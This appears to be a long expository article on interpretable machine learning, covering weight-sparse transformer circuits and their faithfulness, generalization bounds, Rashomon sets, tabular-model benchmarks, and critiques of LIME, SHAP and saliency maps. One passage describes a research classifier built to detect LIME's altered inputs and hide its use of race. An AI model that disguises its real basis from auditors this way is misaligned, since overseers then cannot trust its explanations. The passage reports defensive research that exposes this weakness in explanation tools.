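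The usual target was a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the correct answer a probability of about 86%. Circuit size was the number of nonzero weights connecting the remaining units. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model that predicted code about equally well.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 units and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later layer finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. Another circuit estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that very long lists would dilute the average and cause errors. This prediction was correct, and similarly capable dense models made the same errors.

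Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable capability, both to train and to run. This is partly because graphics processors get most of their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and they can't skip zeros scattered through a block. On one common chip, the hardware for block multiplication performs about 989 trillion operations per second, while the rest of the chip performs about 60 trillion. Gao and colleagues argue that even a specially designed chip could not close the gap, because it would need extra space to route each weight separately.

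Their training method is also wasteful, because many neurons end up never responding to any input and the program still computes gradients for weights that it then sets to zero. Better methods could reduce this waste, but the researchers doubt that weight-sparse models will ever match the most capable dense ones.

Sparsity does not always require more computation. *When Data Is Scarce* (2026) reports sparse language models that matched the accuracy of dense ones with about 8–10 times fewer arithmetic operations in training. Their sparsity level was chosen for efficiency with limited data, whereas OpenAI's researchers made their models sparse enough for people to trace individual connections.

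With the number of nonzero weights fixed, wider models were more capable and easier to interpret. But they were difficult to keep interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes the same limit. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) used larger models, with about 416 million weights, but set at most 90% of them to zero, leaving at least about 42 million nonzero.

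### What the extra computation buys

A small circuit is useful only if it shows what the full model does. A 2026 replication, *weak sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, found that sparse models had smaller circuits on three language tasks, though the difference was less clear on one of them. It then applied the same pruning method to a nonsense task, in which the model had to follow a man's name with "is" and a woman's with "when". The method found a circuit of about 30 units that was right more than 95% of the time, compared with about ten units for the real task of choosing "he" or "she". The method can therefore assemble a working circuit for something the model never learned to do.

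In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. The examples used for pruning always paired a man's name with a woman's, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. When both names had the same gender, the full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81%, but many of the circuits gave it almost none because they used a different rule from the model's.

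These experiments switched units off by setting them to zero, whereas OpenAI set them to their average values. Using zero gave smaller circuits and may have made the problem worse. The results are stronger evidence against the pruning method than against sparse training. But the 16-fold reduction was measured on pruned circuits, so it is uncertain how much the extra computation has improved understanding.

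Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examined individual weights rather than circuits. They set a weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote a rule describing those places, such as "after verbs of speech". To test the rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied, and then only where it didn't. A rule passed if, reliably and on new text, the first restoration recovered at least 75% of the lost performance and the second at most 25%.

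By this test, 15.0% of the sampled nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model were interpretable, as were 9.6% in a second sparse model. The rate was 1.5% for a dense model with the same design as the second sparse model and 0.4% for another dense model. Sparse training helps, but most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still have no short description that passes the test.

### Cheaper kinds of sparsity

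One way to save computation is to start from a dense model that somebody has already trained. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, replace each matrix of weights with the product of two sparse ones:

$$W\approx AB,\qquad \lVert A\rVert_0+\lVert B\rVert_0\le K.$$

Here $W$ is the original matrix, $\lVert\cdot\rVert_0$ counts nonzero entries, and $K$ is the limit. Each column of $A$ and the matching row of $B$ form a small unit that reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. Finding the best pair of matrices is NP-hard, so the method alternates between them, improving one while holding the other fixed.

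Researchers replaced all 48 weight matrices in the main layers of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, with sparse approximations, then adjusted the nonzero entries. The resulting model had a loss of 3.44, compared with 3.45 for a model trained to be sparse from the start with about the same number of nonzero weights. The conversion used 20.6 million tokens of text, about 140 times fewer than the 2.884 billion used to train the other model. That count excludes the text used to train GPT-2 itself, so the reduction mainly helps people who already have a dense model. The new matrices only approximate the old ones, and a company that keeps using the dense model while studying the sparse version is relying on a post-hoc explanation.

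Another option is to leave the weights dense but let only a few neurons respond at a time. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, did this in 28 small models trained on children's stories, and trained seven more without the limit for comparison. They fitted the loss with

$$L=1.696\cdot M^{-0.038}\cdot K^{-0.015},$$

where $M$ is the relative width of the layers and $K$ is now the number of neurons allowed to respond in each layer. Cutting $K$ from 64 to 8 raises the loss, and making the layers about 2.3 times wider brings it back down.

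The figure of 2.3 comes from comparing two models that are both already sparse. The most closely studied model, which used eight of 8,192 neurons per layer, had about the same loss as an ordinary model one-eighth as wide. The computer also has to calculate all 8,192 responses to find the eight largest. But the neurons were much easier to describe. Given a description of a neuron, a language model correctly predicted where it would respond 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in the ordinary model and 50% for guessing.

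### How much data a class of models needs

Restricting the class of models can reduce the amount of data needed for training. If the class is large enough, some models will fit the training cases well by luck and do badly on new ones. A smaller class makes this less likely.

Take a single model chosen before anyone looks at the data. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, says that its true error rate exceeds its error rate on $n$ random cases by $\epsilon$ or more with a probability of at most $e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$. If the class $\mathcal{F}$ contains $|\mathcal{F}|$ models, the probability that this happens to any of them is at most $|\mathcal{F}|$ times as large. Setting that product equal to a small number $\delta$ and solving for $\epsilon$ gives the bound. With a probability of at least $1-\delta$, every model in the class satisfies

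$$\text{true error}\ \le\ \text{training error}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal{F}|+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Consider scoring systems that use exactly five of 20 yes-or-no features, with nonzero integer weights between −5 and 5 and a fixed cut-off for predicting "yes". There are 15,504 ways to choose the features and 100,000 ways to give them points, which makes about 1.55 billion models. With $\delta=0.05$ and 1,000 cases, the margin is

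$$\sqrt{\frac{21.16+3.00}{2{,}000}}\approx 0.11,$$

or 11 percentage points. A score that gets 15% of the training cases wrong would therefore get at most about 26% of new cases wrong, provided they come from the same population. The table compares this class with others, again with $\delta=0.05$.

| Permitted models | Number of models | Margin, 1,000 cases | Margin, 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
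| One model, chosen beforehand | 1 | 3.9 points | 1.2 points |
| Five nonzero weights from −5 to 5 | 1.55 billion | 11.0 points | 3.5 points |
| Any integer weights from −5 to 5 | 6.7 × 10²⁰ | 16.0 points | 5.0 points |
| Every yes-or-no function of the features | 2¹′⁰⁴⁸′⁵⁷⁶ | over 100 points | over 100 points |

Twenty yes-or-no features have 1,048,576 possible combinations, and an unrestricted function can give a separate answer for each. The resulting bound on the error rate is above 100%, so it is uninformative. Reducing the margin to 11 percentage points would take about 30 million cases. Most of the improvement comes from requiring the model to add up integer points. Limiting the score to five features only reduces the margin from 16 to 11 percentage points, because the margin depends on the logarithm of the number of models.

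The bound also doesn't depend on whether anyone can understand the models. A list of 1.55 billion incomprehensible neural networks, fixed in advance, would have the same margin. Large networks often predict well even though their classes are far too big for this bound to guarantee good performance.

A developer can also set aside 1,000 cases and test only the finished model on them. The margin is then 3.9 points, as in the first row of the table, whether the model is a score or a black box. Restricting the model class is therefore most useful when data are too scarce to set many cases aside, as with a rare disease.

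The bound leaves out error caused by too narrow a class of models. If an outcome occurs when exactly one of two switches is on, every scoring system misclassifies at least one of the four combinations, so its error rate is at least 25% when the combinations are equally common. With 10,000 cases, the bound can guarantee that the best scoring system's true error is not much above 25%, but no amount of data will bring that error below 25%.

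### The work of analysts and domain experts

Rudin and colleagues give three reasons why interpretable models can take longer to build. The optimization may be hard, people who read the model usually discover problems with the data, and the right definition of interpretability may emerge only after several rounds of work with experts.

To build an interpretable model that predicts readmission, an analyst might first have to turn doctors' notes into features and find out whether "prior admissions" includes transfers between wards. Doctors then decide for which measurements a higher value should only raise the predicted risk. They may reject a rule in the first model because it makes no medical sense, and the analyst then has to trace the cause, change the data or the constraints, and train again. A neural network can often take the notes as they are, and doctors won't reject a strange rule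 in it because they can't see one. Rudin concedes that a black box is much easier to build when the data is clean, complete and free of misleading patterns.

Black-box models need some of this data cleaning too. If "prior admissions" means different things in different hospitals, a black box trained on it will also make mistakes. Its developer saves time only by leaving the problem unfixed, so counting all the data cleaning as extra work required by interpretability would overstate the difference.

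Labelling concepts is more clearly extra work. Suppose a radiologist needs 15 seconds to judge each of ten features in an X-ray. Labelling 10,000 X-rays would take about 417 hours, or more than ten working weeks, before anyone could train a concept bottleneck. ProtoPNet needs only a species name for each photograph, but someone still has to work out what its prototypes mean. Madsen and colleagues could not have labelled a trillion tokens by hand, so their labelling program replaces most of the human work with computation. People still need to check that its labels mean what they appear to mean.

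Interpreting the trained model also takes time. Gao and colleagues spent about one researcher-day on each of the three circuits they interpreted by hand, which they had picked because the circuits looked simple. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim automated the interpretation of single weights, but their program generates 100 candidate descriptions for each weight, and a sparse transformer has at least tens of thousands of nonzero weights.

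### Whether the effort pays for itself

Rudin replies that for high-stakes decisions, the time of analysts and computers costs less than a flawed or overly complicated model. As a rough calculation, if an interpretable model takes an extra $100,000 of work and each serious mistake costs $10,000, the model must prevent ten mistakes to recover the extra cost. That seems achievable for a system that makes 50,000 decisions, where it means preventing one mistake per 5,000 decisions, but it is a lot to ask in a clinic that will use the model on 200 patients, where it means one per 20.

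The calculation assumes that being able to read the model prevents mistakes. Rudin supports this with three cases. During the 2018 California wildfires, Google displayed air-quality predictions from a company called BreezoMeter that described the air as good when other sources showed it was dangerous. Another group found that a neural network for chest X-rays had learned to use the word "portable", which appeared in some images and indicated the type of X-ray machine. In Rudin's project on New York's electrical grid, fixing the data after reading the models improved predictions more than changing the algorithm did.

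The first two cases show that a flawed model can be dangerous or misleading, but not what resources an interpretable one would have required or whether it would have avoided the flaw. Nobody outside BreezoMeter knows why its model failed, and a readable model trained on the same faulty measurements might have failed too. The researchers who studied the X-ray network found its flaw even though it was a black box. The New York project is better evidence because the same team saw the benefit of reading its models. But it is only one project, described by someone who worked on it. The description reports a gain in predictive performance but not the hours spent.

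Rudin also mentions a collaborator who spent months trying to build a medical score the traditional way, adding and removing variables and rounding the points by hand, before getting help from RiskSLIM. This example suggests that optimization can save experts a good deal of that work, but it doesn't show how the effort of making a score compares with that of building a black box.

A direct test would be to give several teams the same data and budget, ask some for an interpretable model and the others for a black box, and count the hours spent and the mistakes made in use. Rudin's claim is plausible for large systems and serious mistakes, but nobody has measured how often it holds. She also acknowledges that many organisations have no analysts who know how to build interpretable models, so they would have to hire or train people first.

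Small organisations can share a score instead of each developing their own. One team can develop it and publish it on a single page for thousands of clinics to use. Each clinic still has to check the score on its own patients, but that takes far less work than building a new one.

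## Whether interpretable models are less accurate

The extra work of building an interpretable model is easier to justify if the model predicts as well as a black box. Leo Breiman thought it usually would not. In a 2001 paper on two cultures of statistical modelling, he called the conflict between simplicity and accuracy the Occam dilemma and wrote that "simple and interpretable functions do not make the most accurate predictors". His random forest, which combines the votes of many trees, predicts better than a single tree but lacks its readability.

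Rudin calls the trade-off between interpretability and accuracy a myth. In their survey, Rudin and colleagues say more cautiously that they see no evidence of a general trade-off, especially over a whole project. They concede that sparsity almost always reduces accuracy somewhat, particularly in extremely small models. This is a large concession, because they also say that sparsity is usually part of interpretability for tabular data.

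Some of the disagreement is about which models count as simple. Rudin argues that Breiman was thinking of linear models and CART trees, whereas she includes GAMs and optimized trees that fit on an index card or a sheet of paper. Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac, objected to Breiman's claim at the time. His models did as well on test data with 27 features as with 36, and his scorecard slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman replied that this was an exception.

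### Training data, new cases and whole projects

A constraint can never improve the best possible fit to the training data, because it only rules out models. If the best tree of any size gets 2% of the training cases wrong, the best five-leaf tree gets at least 2% wrong.

The large tree may have reached 2% training error by giving many patients a leaf of their own, and it might get 24% of new patients wrong. A five-leaf tree that gets 20% of the training cases wrong might get only 21% of new patients wrong. Limiting the tree to five leaves would then increase training error by 18 percentage points but reduce error on new patients by three. With other data, the large tree could have lower error on both training cases and new patients.

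Rudin also makes a stronger claim, that readable models improve the whole project because they expose errors in the data. Her main example is a project, begun in 2007, to predict manhole fires and explosions in New York's electrical grid. Boosting and support vector machines, both black boxes, did no better than logistic regression. But power engineers could understand the logistic regressions, and their comments helped the team correct the data and refine the problem. The team's most accurate models were sparse and used features developed during this process.

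This example supports inspecting models during a project, but it doesn't show which model to use at the end. A team could use a logistic regression to help clean its data and then train a black-box model on the cleaned data. That would have gained nothing in New York but might elsewhere, so the final choice still depends on how well each model predicts new cases.

### The Rashomon set

Rudin's explanation for the success of simple models is that many datasets allow a great number of good models, some of which are likely to be simple. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, turn this into a mathematical argument. In symbols, the Rashomon set for a class $\mathcal{F}$ and a margin $\theta$ is

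$$\hat R(\mathcal{F},\theta)=\{f\in\mathcal{F}:\hat L(f)\le\hat L(\hat f)+\theta\},$$

where $\hat L$ is the average training loss and $\hat f$ is the best model in the class. If the best tree gets 20% of cases wrong and $\theta$ is 0.01, the set contains every tree that gets at most 21% wrong. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*, in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. The Rashomon ratio is the set's share of the whole class. If 2,000 of a million trees are good, the ratio is 0.2%.

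The argument assumes that outcomes are noisy, that noise leaves many models about equally good, and that simple functions lie close to complicated ones. If all three hold, some of the good models should be simple.

### From noise to many good models

Many outcomes in medicine and criminal justice depend partly on chance. Whether a released prisoner is arrested again may depend on whether he happens to find a job. Noise of this kind narrows the gaps between models. If a random share $\rho$ of the outcomes flips, a model with an error rate of $e$ can expect a new error rate of

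$$e(1-\rho)+(1-e)\rho=\rho+(1-2\rho)e.$$

With $\rho=0.2$, error rates of 10% and 14% become 26% and 28.4%. The gap shrinks from 4 percentage points to 2.4, so the second model is now within 3 points of the first.

A small measured gap is weaker evidence that a simple model is good enough when the noise comes from clerical errors rather than chance. If chance really changes one outcome in five, the second model makes only 2.4 more mistakes per 100 people. If clerks instead recorded one outcome in five wrongly, the measured difference is still 2.4, but the model makes four more mistakes per 100 about what actually happened. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, cite reports that 8–38.5% of the labels in real datasets are noisy, and suspect that clerical errors cause some of this.

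The 2023 paper also describes how noise can indirectly lead analysts to simpler models. Noise makes the loss vary more between cases, so training performance becomes a worse guide to performance on new ones. Analysts who notice this during cross-validation switch to a simpler class of models. On four datasets, cross-validation selected shallower CART trees as the researchers added noise. Good models also make up a larger share of a simpler class. On 14 datasets, this share, the Rashomon ratio, fell as the researchers increased tree depth from one question to seven.

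A class with a larger share of good models can still have fewer of them. If 100 of 10,000 shallow trees and a million of a billion deep trees are good, the shallow class has the higher ratio (1% versus 0.1%), but the deep class has 10,000 times as many good trees. The definition also compares each model with the best one in its own class, so if every shallow tree is equally bad, they all belong to the shallow class's Rashomon set and the ratio is 100%.

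Even a large set of models may contain little variety. For example, a model that includes age in both years and days can divide the weight between them in infinitely many ways without changing any prediction. Semenova and colleagues therefore also define a ratio that counts distinct patterns of predictions instead of models.

### From many good models to a simple one

The last premise is that simple models lie close to complicated ones. Suppose the loss changes by at most $K$ times the distance between two models, and a simple model $f_1$ lies within a distance $\delta$ of a good model $f_2$. Then

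$$\hat L(f_1)\le\hat L(f_2)+K\delta.$$

If the loss of $f_2$ is at least $K\delta$ below the limit, $f_1$ is also in the Rashomon set. A larger set can hold more good models that are far apart, each with its own simple neighbour, so the theorem can guarantee a larger number of simple models.

This can fail if a small change in a prediction can make the loss jump. The error rate is such a loss, since moving a predicted risk from 49% to 51% can turn a right answer into a wrong one. This can also fail if all the simple models are far from the good ones. In the earlier example with two switches, additive models get at least 25% of cases wrong. If chance then flips 20% of the outcomes, the best additive model gets 35% wrong and the best possible model gets 20% wrong, so the noise narrows the gap from 25 points to 15. A four-leaf tree would match the best possible model, but a developer who tried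 only additive models would not find it.

A mathematically simple model may also be too large to read. By a standard result, a function with $N$ constant pieces can approximate a smooth function of $d$ features with an error proportional to $N^{-1/d}$. With ten features, halving that error takes 1,024 times as many pieces. In part of the 2019 paper, "simpler" means only that a model comes from a smaller class, so the theorem can be true even if the model is too complicated for a nurse to follow.

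Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that most of their conditions are hard to check in practice. They suggest running several standard methods first and looking for a simple model if they all perform about equally well. This is easy and sensible, but similar performance doesn't guarantee that a simple model will match it. Random forests and neural networks can both solve the problem of the two switches, for example, even though an additive model fails on it.

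Rudin limits the argument to noisy problems. In her 2025 reply to Breiman, she says that image recognition has little noise, since a photograph of a chair always shows a chair, and that complicated neural networks dominate it. She writes that such networks have not improved results on noisy problems because they can't.

### Listing every good tree

For small trees, a computer can count the good models directly. TreeFARMS, which Xin, Zhong and others published in 2022, lists every sparse tree in the Rashomon set. It uses a looser version of GOSDT's discard rule. If the best score is 0.14 and the margin is 0.01, GOSDT can discard a partly grown tree with a lower bound of 0.145. TreeFARMS must keep it, because the finished tree might still score below 0.15. Either algorithm can discard a tree with a bound of 0.16.

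A hospital could search the resulting list for trees that need no blood test, or trees in which risk never falls as age increases. Semenova and colleagues (2023) ran TreeFARMS on 12 datasets after flipping up to 25% of the outcomes at random. On average, the number of good trees rose with noise, as their argument implies.

But TreeFARMS compares trees only with the best tree of the permitted size. The list won't show whether a black box is, say, five percentage points more accurate than that tree, so finding out requires testing the two against each other.

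### When a gap may be chance

A test on 1,000 cases is too small to measure such gaps precisely. If a model's true accuracy is 80%, the standard error of its measured accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times0.2}{1{,}000}}\approx0.013,$$

or 1.3 percentage points. About one test in three will miss the true figure by more than that. A model that scores 81% may therefore be no better than one that scores 80%.

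Testing both models on the same cases makes it easier to tell whether a gap in accuracy is due to chance, because only the cases that exactly one model gets right affect the gap. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 cases, only the black box is right on 60 and only the tree is right on 40. The gap is two percentage points, with a standard error of about one. If the split is instead 160 to 140, the gap is still two points but the standard error is 1.7, so chance could easily explain it.

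A test that finds no clear gap doesn't prove that the two models are equally accurate. If exactly one of them is right on 10% of cases, it takes about 4,000 test cases for a one-percentage-point gap in accuracy to reach two standard errors. For a hospital group with 100,000 patients, a gap of that size means 1,000 more mistakes.

### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Older comparisons often used logistic regression as the simple model. In 2021, Rudin and colleagues wrote that even logistic regression was often difficult to beat on tabular data. Since then, researchers have developed tabular foundation models, which are neural networks trained in advance on many tables. TabPFN, the best known, is trained on artificial tables. It then takes a new dataset's training cases as input and predicts the remaining cases without further training.

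The broadest recent comparison is *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), which compares 16 kinds of model on 51 datasets selected from 1,053 candidates. Each selected dataset has between 500 and 250,000 training cases. Of these datasets, *Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence behind state-of-the-art claims, counts 30 with two possible outcomes, eight with more than two, and 13 with a numerical outcome. TabArena scores these by AUC, logistic loss and root mean squared error, respectively.

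TabArena's top four models were two neural networks (TabM and RealMLP) and two boosted-tree methods (LightGBM and CatBoost). TabArena also included EBMs and linear models, which ranked below all four. The top three ranked that high because each averaged many tuned versions of the same model. On the 33 datasets small enough for the second version of TabPFN, it won by a large margin.

TabArena's main ranking uses Elo ratings. A 400-point lead means that a model is expected to win 91% of comparisons, however small the margins. A black box that beat an EBM by 0.001 AUC on nearly every dataset could therefore have a large lead, even though a hospital would have little reason to prefer it.

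Other studies report the size of accuracy gaps, but only between black boxes. *TabTune* (2025) reports mean accuracies of 85–88% for tabular foundation models and 83–86% for boosted trees. On 49 classification datasets, *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) found an average score of 0.854 for TabPFN and 0.828 for XGBoost (95% confidence interval for the difference, 0.010 to 0.047). TabPFN is a neural network, so these results count against Rudin's claim that neural networks cannot noticeably improve results on noisy problems, although some of the benchmark datasets have little noise.

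On clinical data, the ranking of methods varies. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (October 2026) compared the third version of TabPFN with boosted trees on eight datasets. The table gives the scores for six, with the reported uncertainty. On the other two, both methods scored at least 0.997.

| Dataset | XGBoost | TabPFN-3 | TabPFN-3's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.828 ± 0.022 | 0.842 ± 0.028 | 0.014 |
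| Heart disease | 0.885 ± 0.041 | 0.901 ± 0.029 | 0.016 |
| Breast cancer | 0.988 ± 0.008 | 0.995 ± 0.005 | 0.007 |
| SUPPORT2, seriously ill patients | 0.981 ± 0.001 | 0.979 ± 0.001 | −0.002 |
| MIMIC, intensive care | 0.819 ± 0.005 | 0.792 ± 0.010 | −0.027 |
| eICU, intensive care | 0.792 ± 0.002 | 0.759 ± 0.005 | −0.033 |

TabPFN-3's leads on the first three datasets are smaller than the uncertainty in at least one of the scores. The intensive-care results are much clearer, and they favour the boosted trees. To find out whether an interpretable model loses accuracy, a developer should therefore compare it with several black boxes.

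*Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (Jia, Singh and colleagues, 2026) ranked six models by average absolute error on regression datasets with fewer than 2,000 cases and fewer than ten features. The EBM, a type of GAM, did well, with an average rank of 2.26. Only TabPFN did better, at 1.63. XGBoost averaged 3.30, linear regression 4.33, another GAM method 4.65 and a decision tree 4.78.

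Jia and colleagues chose four interactions for the EBM by analysing the predictions of TabPFN, a black box. The EBM still computes its own predictions, so it isn't a post-hoc explanation, but its interactions can involve three features, which are harder to plot than pairs. Ranks again don't show the size of the gaps, and the datasets were small. One of the researchers, Caruana, also helped to develop EBMs.

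These comparisons give little support to Rudin's claim that sparse GAMs and sparse trees are enough for most noisy problems. The support is especially weak for trees, because none of the comparisons reports results for GOSDT or SPLIT. It is also limited for sparse GAMs, because an EBM can have dozens of detailed curves, so its success is better evidence that additive models can be accurate than that sparse ones can.

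Another approach is to make part of a foundation model interpretable. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, replace the last layer so that every prediction is a weighted average of the outcomes of training cases. If three past patients have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the first two died, the predicted risk is 80%. The researchers report performance on par with other foundation models on 55 datasets. A doctor can look up the three patients, but the weights come from layers she can't interpret. If the model spreads the weight over thousands of patients, looking them up won't help her much.

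### Rare and costly errors

Two models can have similar accuracy but differ greatly in how often they make the most harmful errors. Suppose 100 of 10,000 patients have a dangerous disease. A scoring system misses 20 of them and raises 300 false alarms, while a black box misses 40 and raises 200. The black box is more accurate, at 97.6% compared with 96.8%. But if a missed case does as much harm as 50 false alarms, the scoring system's errors do as much harm as 1,300 false alarms, and the black box's errors do as much as 2,200.

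With other numbers, the black box could be the safer model. A hospital should therefore compare the models at the cut-offs it would use, and count missed cases and false alarms separately. AUC doesn't replace these counts, because it averages over every possible cut-off. In Koklev's bankruptcy data, for example, the small loss of AUC understated how much worse the constrained models were at finding the rare bankruptcies.

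Small groups pose a similar problem for sparse models. Dropping a feature might raise the error rate by 20 percentage points for the 2% of patients with an unusual condition and leave it unchanged for everyone else. The overall error rate would rise by 0.4 points, well within the standard error of a test on 1,000 cases. A test on those patients alone could reveal the loss, but a sample of 1,000 would include only about 20 of them.

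### When good models disagree about a person

Two models with the same accuracy can make different mistakes. If each gets 20% of cases wrong, they can disagree about as many as 40% of people. Semenova and colleagues measure this with pattern diversity, the average share of cases on which two good models disagree, counting models with identical predictions only once:

$$\mathrm{div}=\frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_i(1-a_i).$$

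Here $a_i$ is the share of distinct prediction patterns that get case $i$ right. If all the patterns agree on 80% of cases and split evenly on the rest, the diversity is 10%.

They also prove an upper limit on diversity that depends on the best model's error rate. With a margin of one percentage point, the limit is about 8% if the best model gets 2% of cases wrong, and about 35% if it gets 20% wrong. In their experiments, adding noise increased diversity on most datasets. The noise that makes an accurate simple model more likely to exist can therefore also make a person's result depend more on which good model someone picked.

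Rudin regards the choice among good models as an opportunity, because experts can pick one that they find interpretable. An applicant who is refused a loan may disagree, because the choice of model can decide whether she gets it. If 55% of the good trees would refuse her and 45% would accept her, the data do not determine the outcome, and she was refused because someone preferred one tree's layout. The lender could also pick whichever good model suits its own interests and truthfully say that no other is noticeably more accurate.

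Black boxes have the same problem. Retraining a neural network from a different random start may change the applicant's result, and she would probably never learn that another equally accurate network would have accepted her. Averaging many models reduces this dependence on chance, but the combined model is usually too complicated to read.

With sparse trees, a lender can at least use TreeFARMS to calculate what percentage of the good trees would refuse each applicant. If 99% would, the choice of tree hardly matters for that applicant. If only about half would, the lender could send the application to a person or ask for more information. The percentage depends on the margin and on which trees the lender allows, so the lender should set both in advance. It should also write down why it chose a tree before it sees which applicants that tree would refuse.

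## Interpretable models against explained black boxes

Many organisations keep a black box and add a post-hoc explanation, even where an interpretable model might predict as well. Rudin argues that this is a poor substitute in high-stakes decisions. Her argument has four steps:

- An explanation that always matched the black box could replace it, so nobody would need the black box.
- An explanation that doesn't always match is wrong about some cases.
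- Users can't tell which cases those are, so they can trust neither the explanation nor the black box.
- High-stakes decisions therefore need models that people can read directly.

### Local and partial explanations

An explanation that imitates the whole model can replace it, but many explanations cover only part of the model. Suppose a black box predicts "yes" when exactly one of two switches is on. When the first switch is off, the model predicts "yes" if the second is on and "no" if it is off. This explanation is correct for every case with the first switch off, but it can't replace the model because the rule reverses when the first switch is on.

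Two such statements describe this model completely. Describing a large neural network might take millions, more than anyone could read, but a loan applicant needs only the one that applies to her.

A partial account can also hold for every input. The solver described in the section on monotonicity can prove that an ordinary network's predicted risk never falls as debt rises within a stated range. The proof leaves the rest of the network's behaviour unexplained, but it has no exceptions within that range. Rudin's statement that explanations "must be wrong" therefore depends on her defining an explanation as a second model meant to copy most of the first one's behaviour.

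### What agreement measures

Rudin gives the example of an explanation model that agrees with the black box 90% of the time. A tenth of its explanations are wrong, so she concludes that users can't trust them.

A high agreement rate can make an explanation look better than it is. If a lender's model approves 950 of 1,000 applicants, a rule that approves everyone agrees with the model 95% of the time. But the rule is wrong about all 50 refusals, which are the decisions people ask about.

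But some of the errors are easy to notice. If the imitation approves an applicant whom the black box refused, anyone who can see both outputs knows that the imitation has failed for her.

Errors in an imitation are harder to notice when it gives the same answer as the black box for different reasons. Rudin points out that most models of reoffending use age and criminal history but not race. Race is correlated with both in the data, so an imitation could use race and still match the predictions well. She thinks ProPublica's journalists made this mistake when they analysed COMPAS. Even 100% agreement would not show that the two models use the same features, so she suggests calling such imitations "summaries of predictions" or "trends".

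Someone with access to the black box can test a stated reason by changing the feature it cites and checking whether the prediction changes, but an applicant usually can't. The claim that users can't tell good explanations from bad ones therefore applies more to the people affected by a decision than to a lender or a regulator.

The argument is weaker when it moves from distrusting the explanation to distrusting the black box. A hospital can measure a black box's error rate on thousands of new patients without explaining any of its predictions, and a bad explanation doesn't change that error rate. But as Rudin notes, a bad explanation does leave the hospital with two models to debug instead of one.

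She also argues that black boxes are hard to combine with information from outside the database. Suppose a loan officer knows that an applicant missed three payments while in hospital. A scoring system shows how many points the missed payments added, so the officer can discount them, although she has to use her own judgement about how much. A black box doesn't show how much of the risk came from those payments.

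### LIME, SHAP, saliency maps and counterfactuals

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) imitates the black box around one case. It makes many altered copies of the case, collects the black box's prediction for each, and fits a sparse linear model that gives more weight to the closest copies:

$$\min_g\ \sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z)\bigr)^2+\Omega(g)$$

Here $f$ is the black box, $g$ is the linear model, and $z$ is an altered copy of the case $x$. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ is larger for copies closer to $x$, and $\Omega(g)$ penalizes complexity. The formula resembles the training objective in the first section, except that $g$ learns to match the black box instead of real outcomes.

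The altered copies are a weak point because they often have combinations of values that no real person has. In 2020, Slack, Hilgard and others built a classifier that judged real people by race but switched to a harmless feature when it detected an altered copy. LIME then often gave the harmless feature as the reason for the classifier's decisions.

LIME can still expose flaws in a classifier that wasn't built to hide them. When Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced it in 2016, they deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. After 27 participants saw LIME's explanations, most named snow as a likely cue and few still trusted the classifier. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) describes a harder test, in which people predict what a model will do with new or altered inputs. The researchers balanced the model's right and wrong predictions so that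 participants couldn't succeed by guessing the true answer. They found clear benefits in only a few cases, one of which was LIME on tabular data.

SHAP, which uses the Shapley values mentioned earlier, assigns each feature a share of the gap between one person's prediction and the average prediction. Suppose a model's average predicted risk of default is 10% and its prediction for one applicant is 30%. If SHAP counts debt first, debt adds 12 points and missed payments add 8. In the other order, missed payments add 14 and debt adds 6. SHAP averages the two orders, so debt gets 9 points and missed payments get 11.

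At each step, SHAP has to fill in values for the features it hasn't yet counted. Suppose two features always agree and the model uses only the first. If SHAP fills in values that fit the known ones, the second feature reveals the first, so each gets half the credit. Sundararajan and Najmi described this problem in 2020. In the same way, a model that ignores race could appear to use it. Filling in values from random people avoids the problem but creates unrealistic cases like the ones that made LIME give wrong explanations. The best defence of SHAP is that its shares always add up to the whole gap. For an additive model, the version with random values also gives each feature a share exactly equal to the height of its curve, measured from the curve's average.

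A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. Rudin shows a photograph whose map for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as its map for "transverse flute". The maps show which parts of the image the network uses, but not how it uses them. She adds that researchers often show only the map for the correct answer, which hides the problem. In 2018, Adebayo and others found that some kinds of map hardly changed when they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones.

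Other kinds of map, including GradCAM, passed Adebayo's tests. Even a crude map can show that a network relies on the wrong part of a picture. Rudin herself writes that an explainable model, not only an interpretable one, would have revealed that the X-ray network relied on the word "portable".

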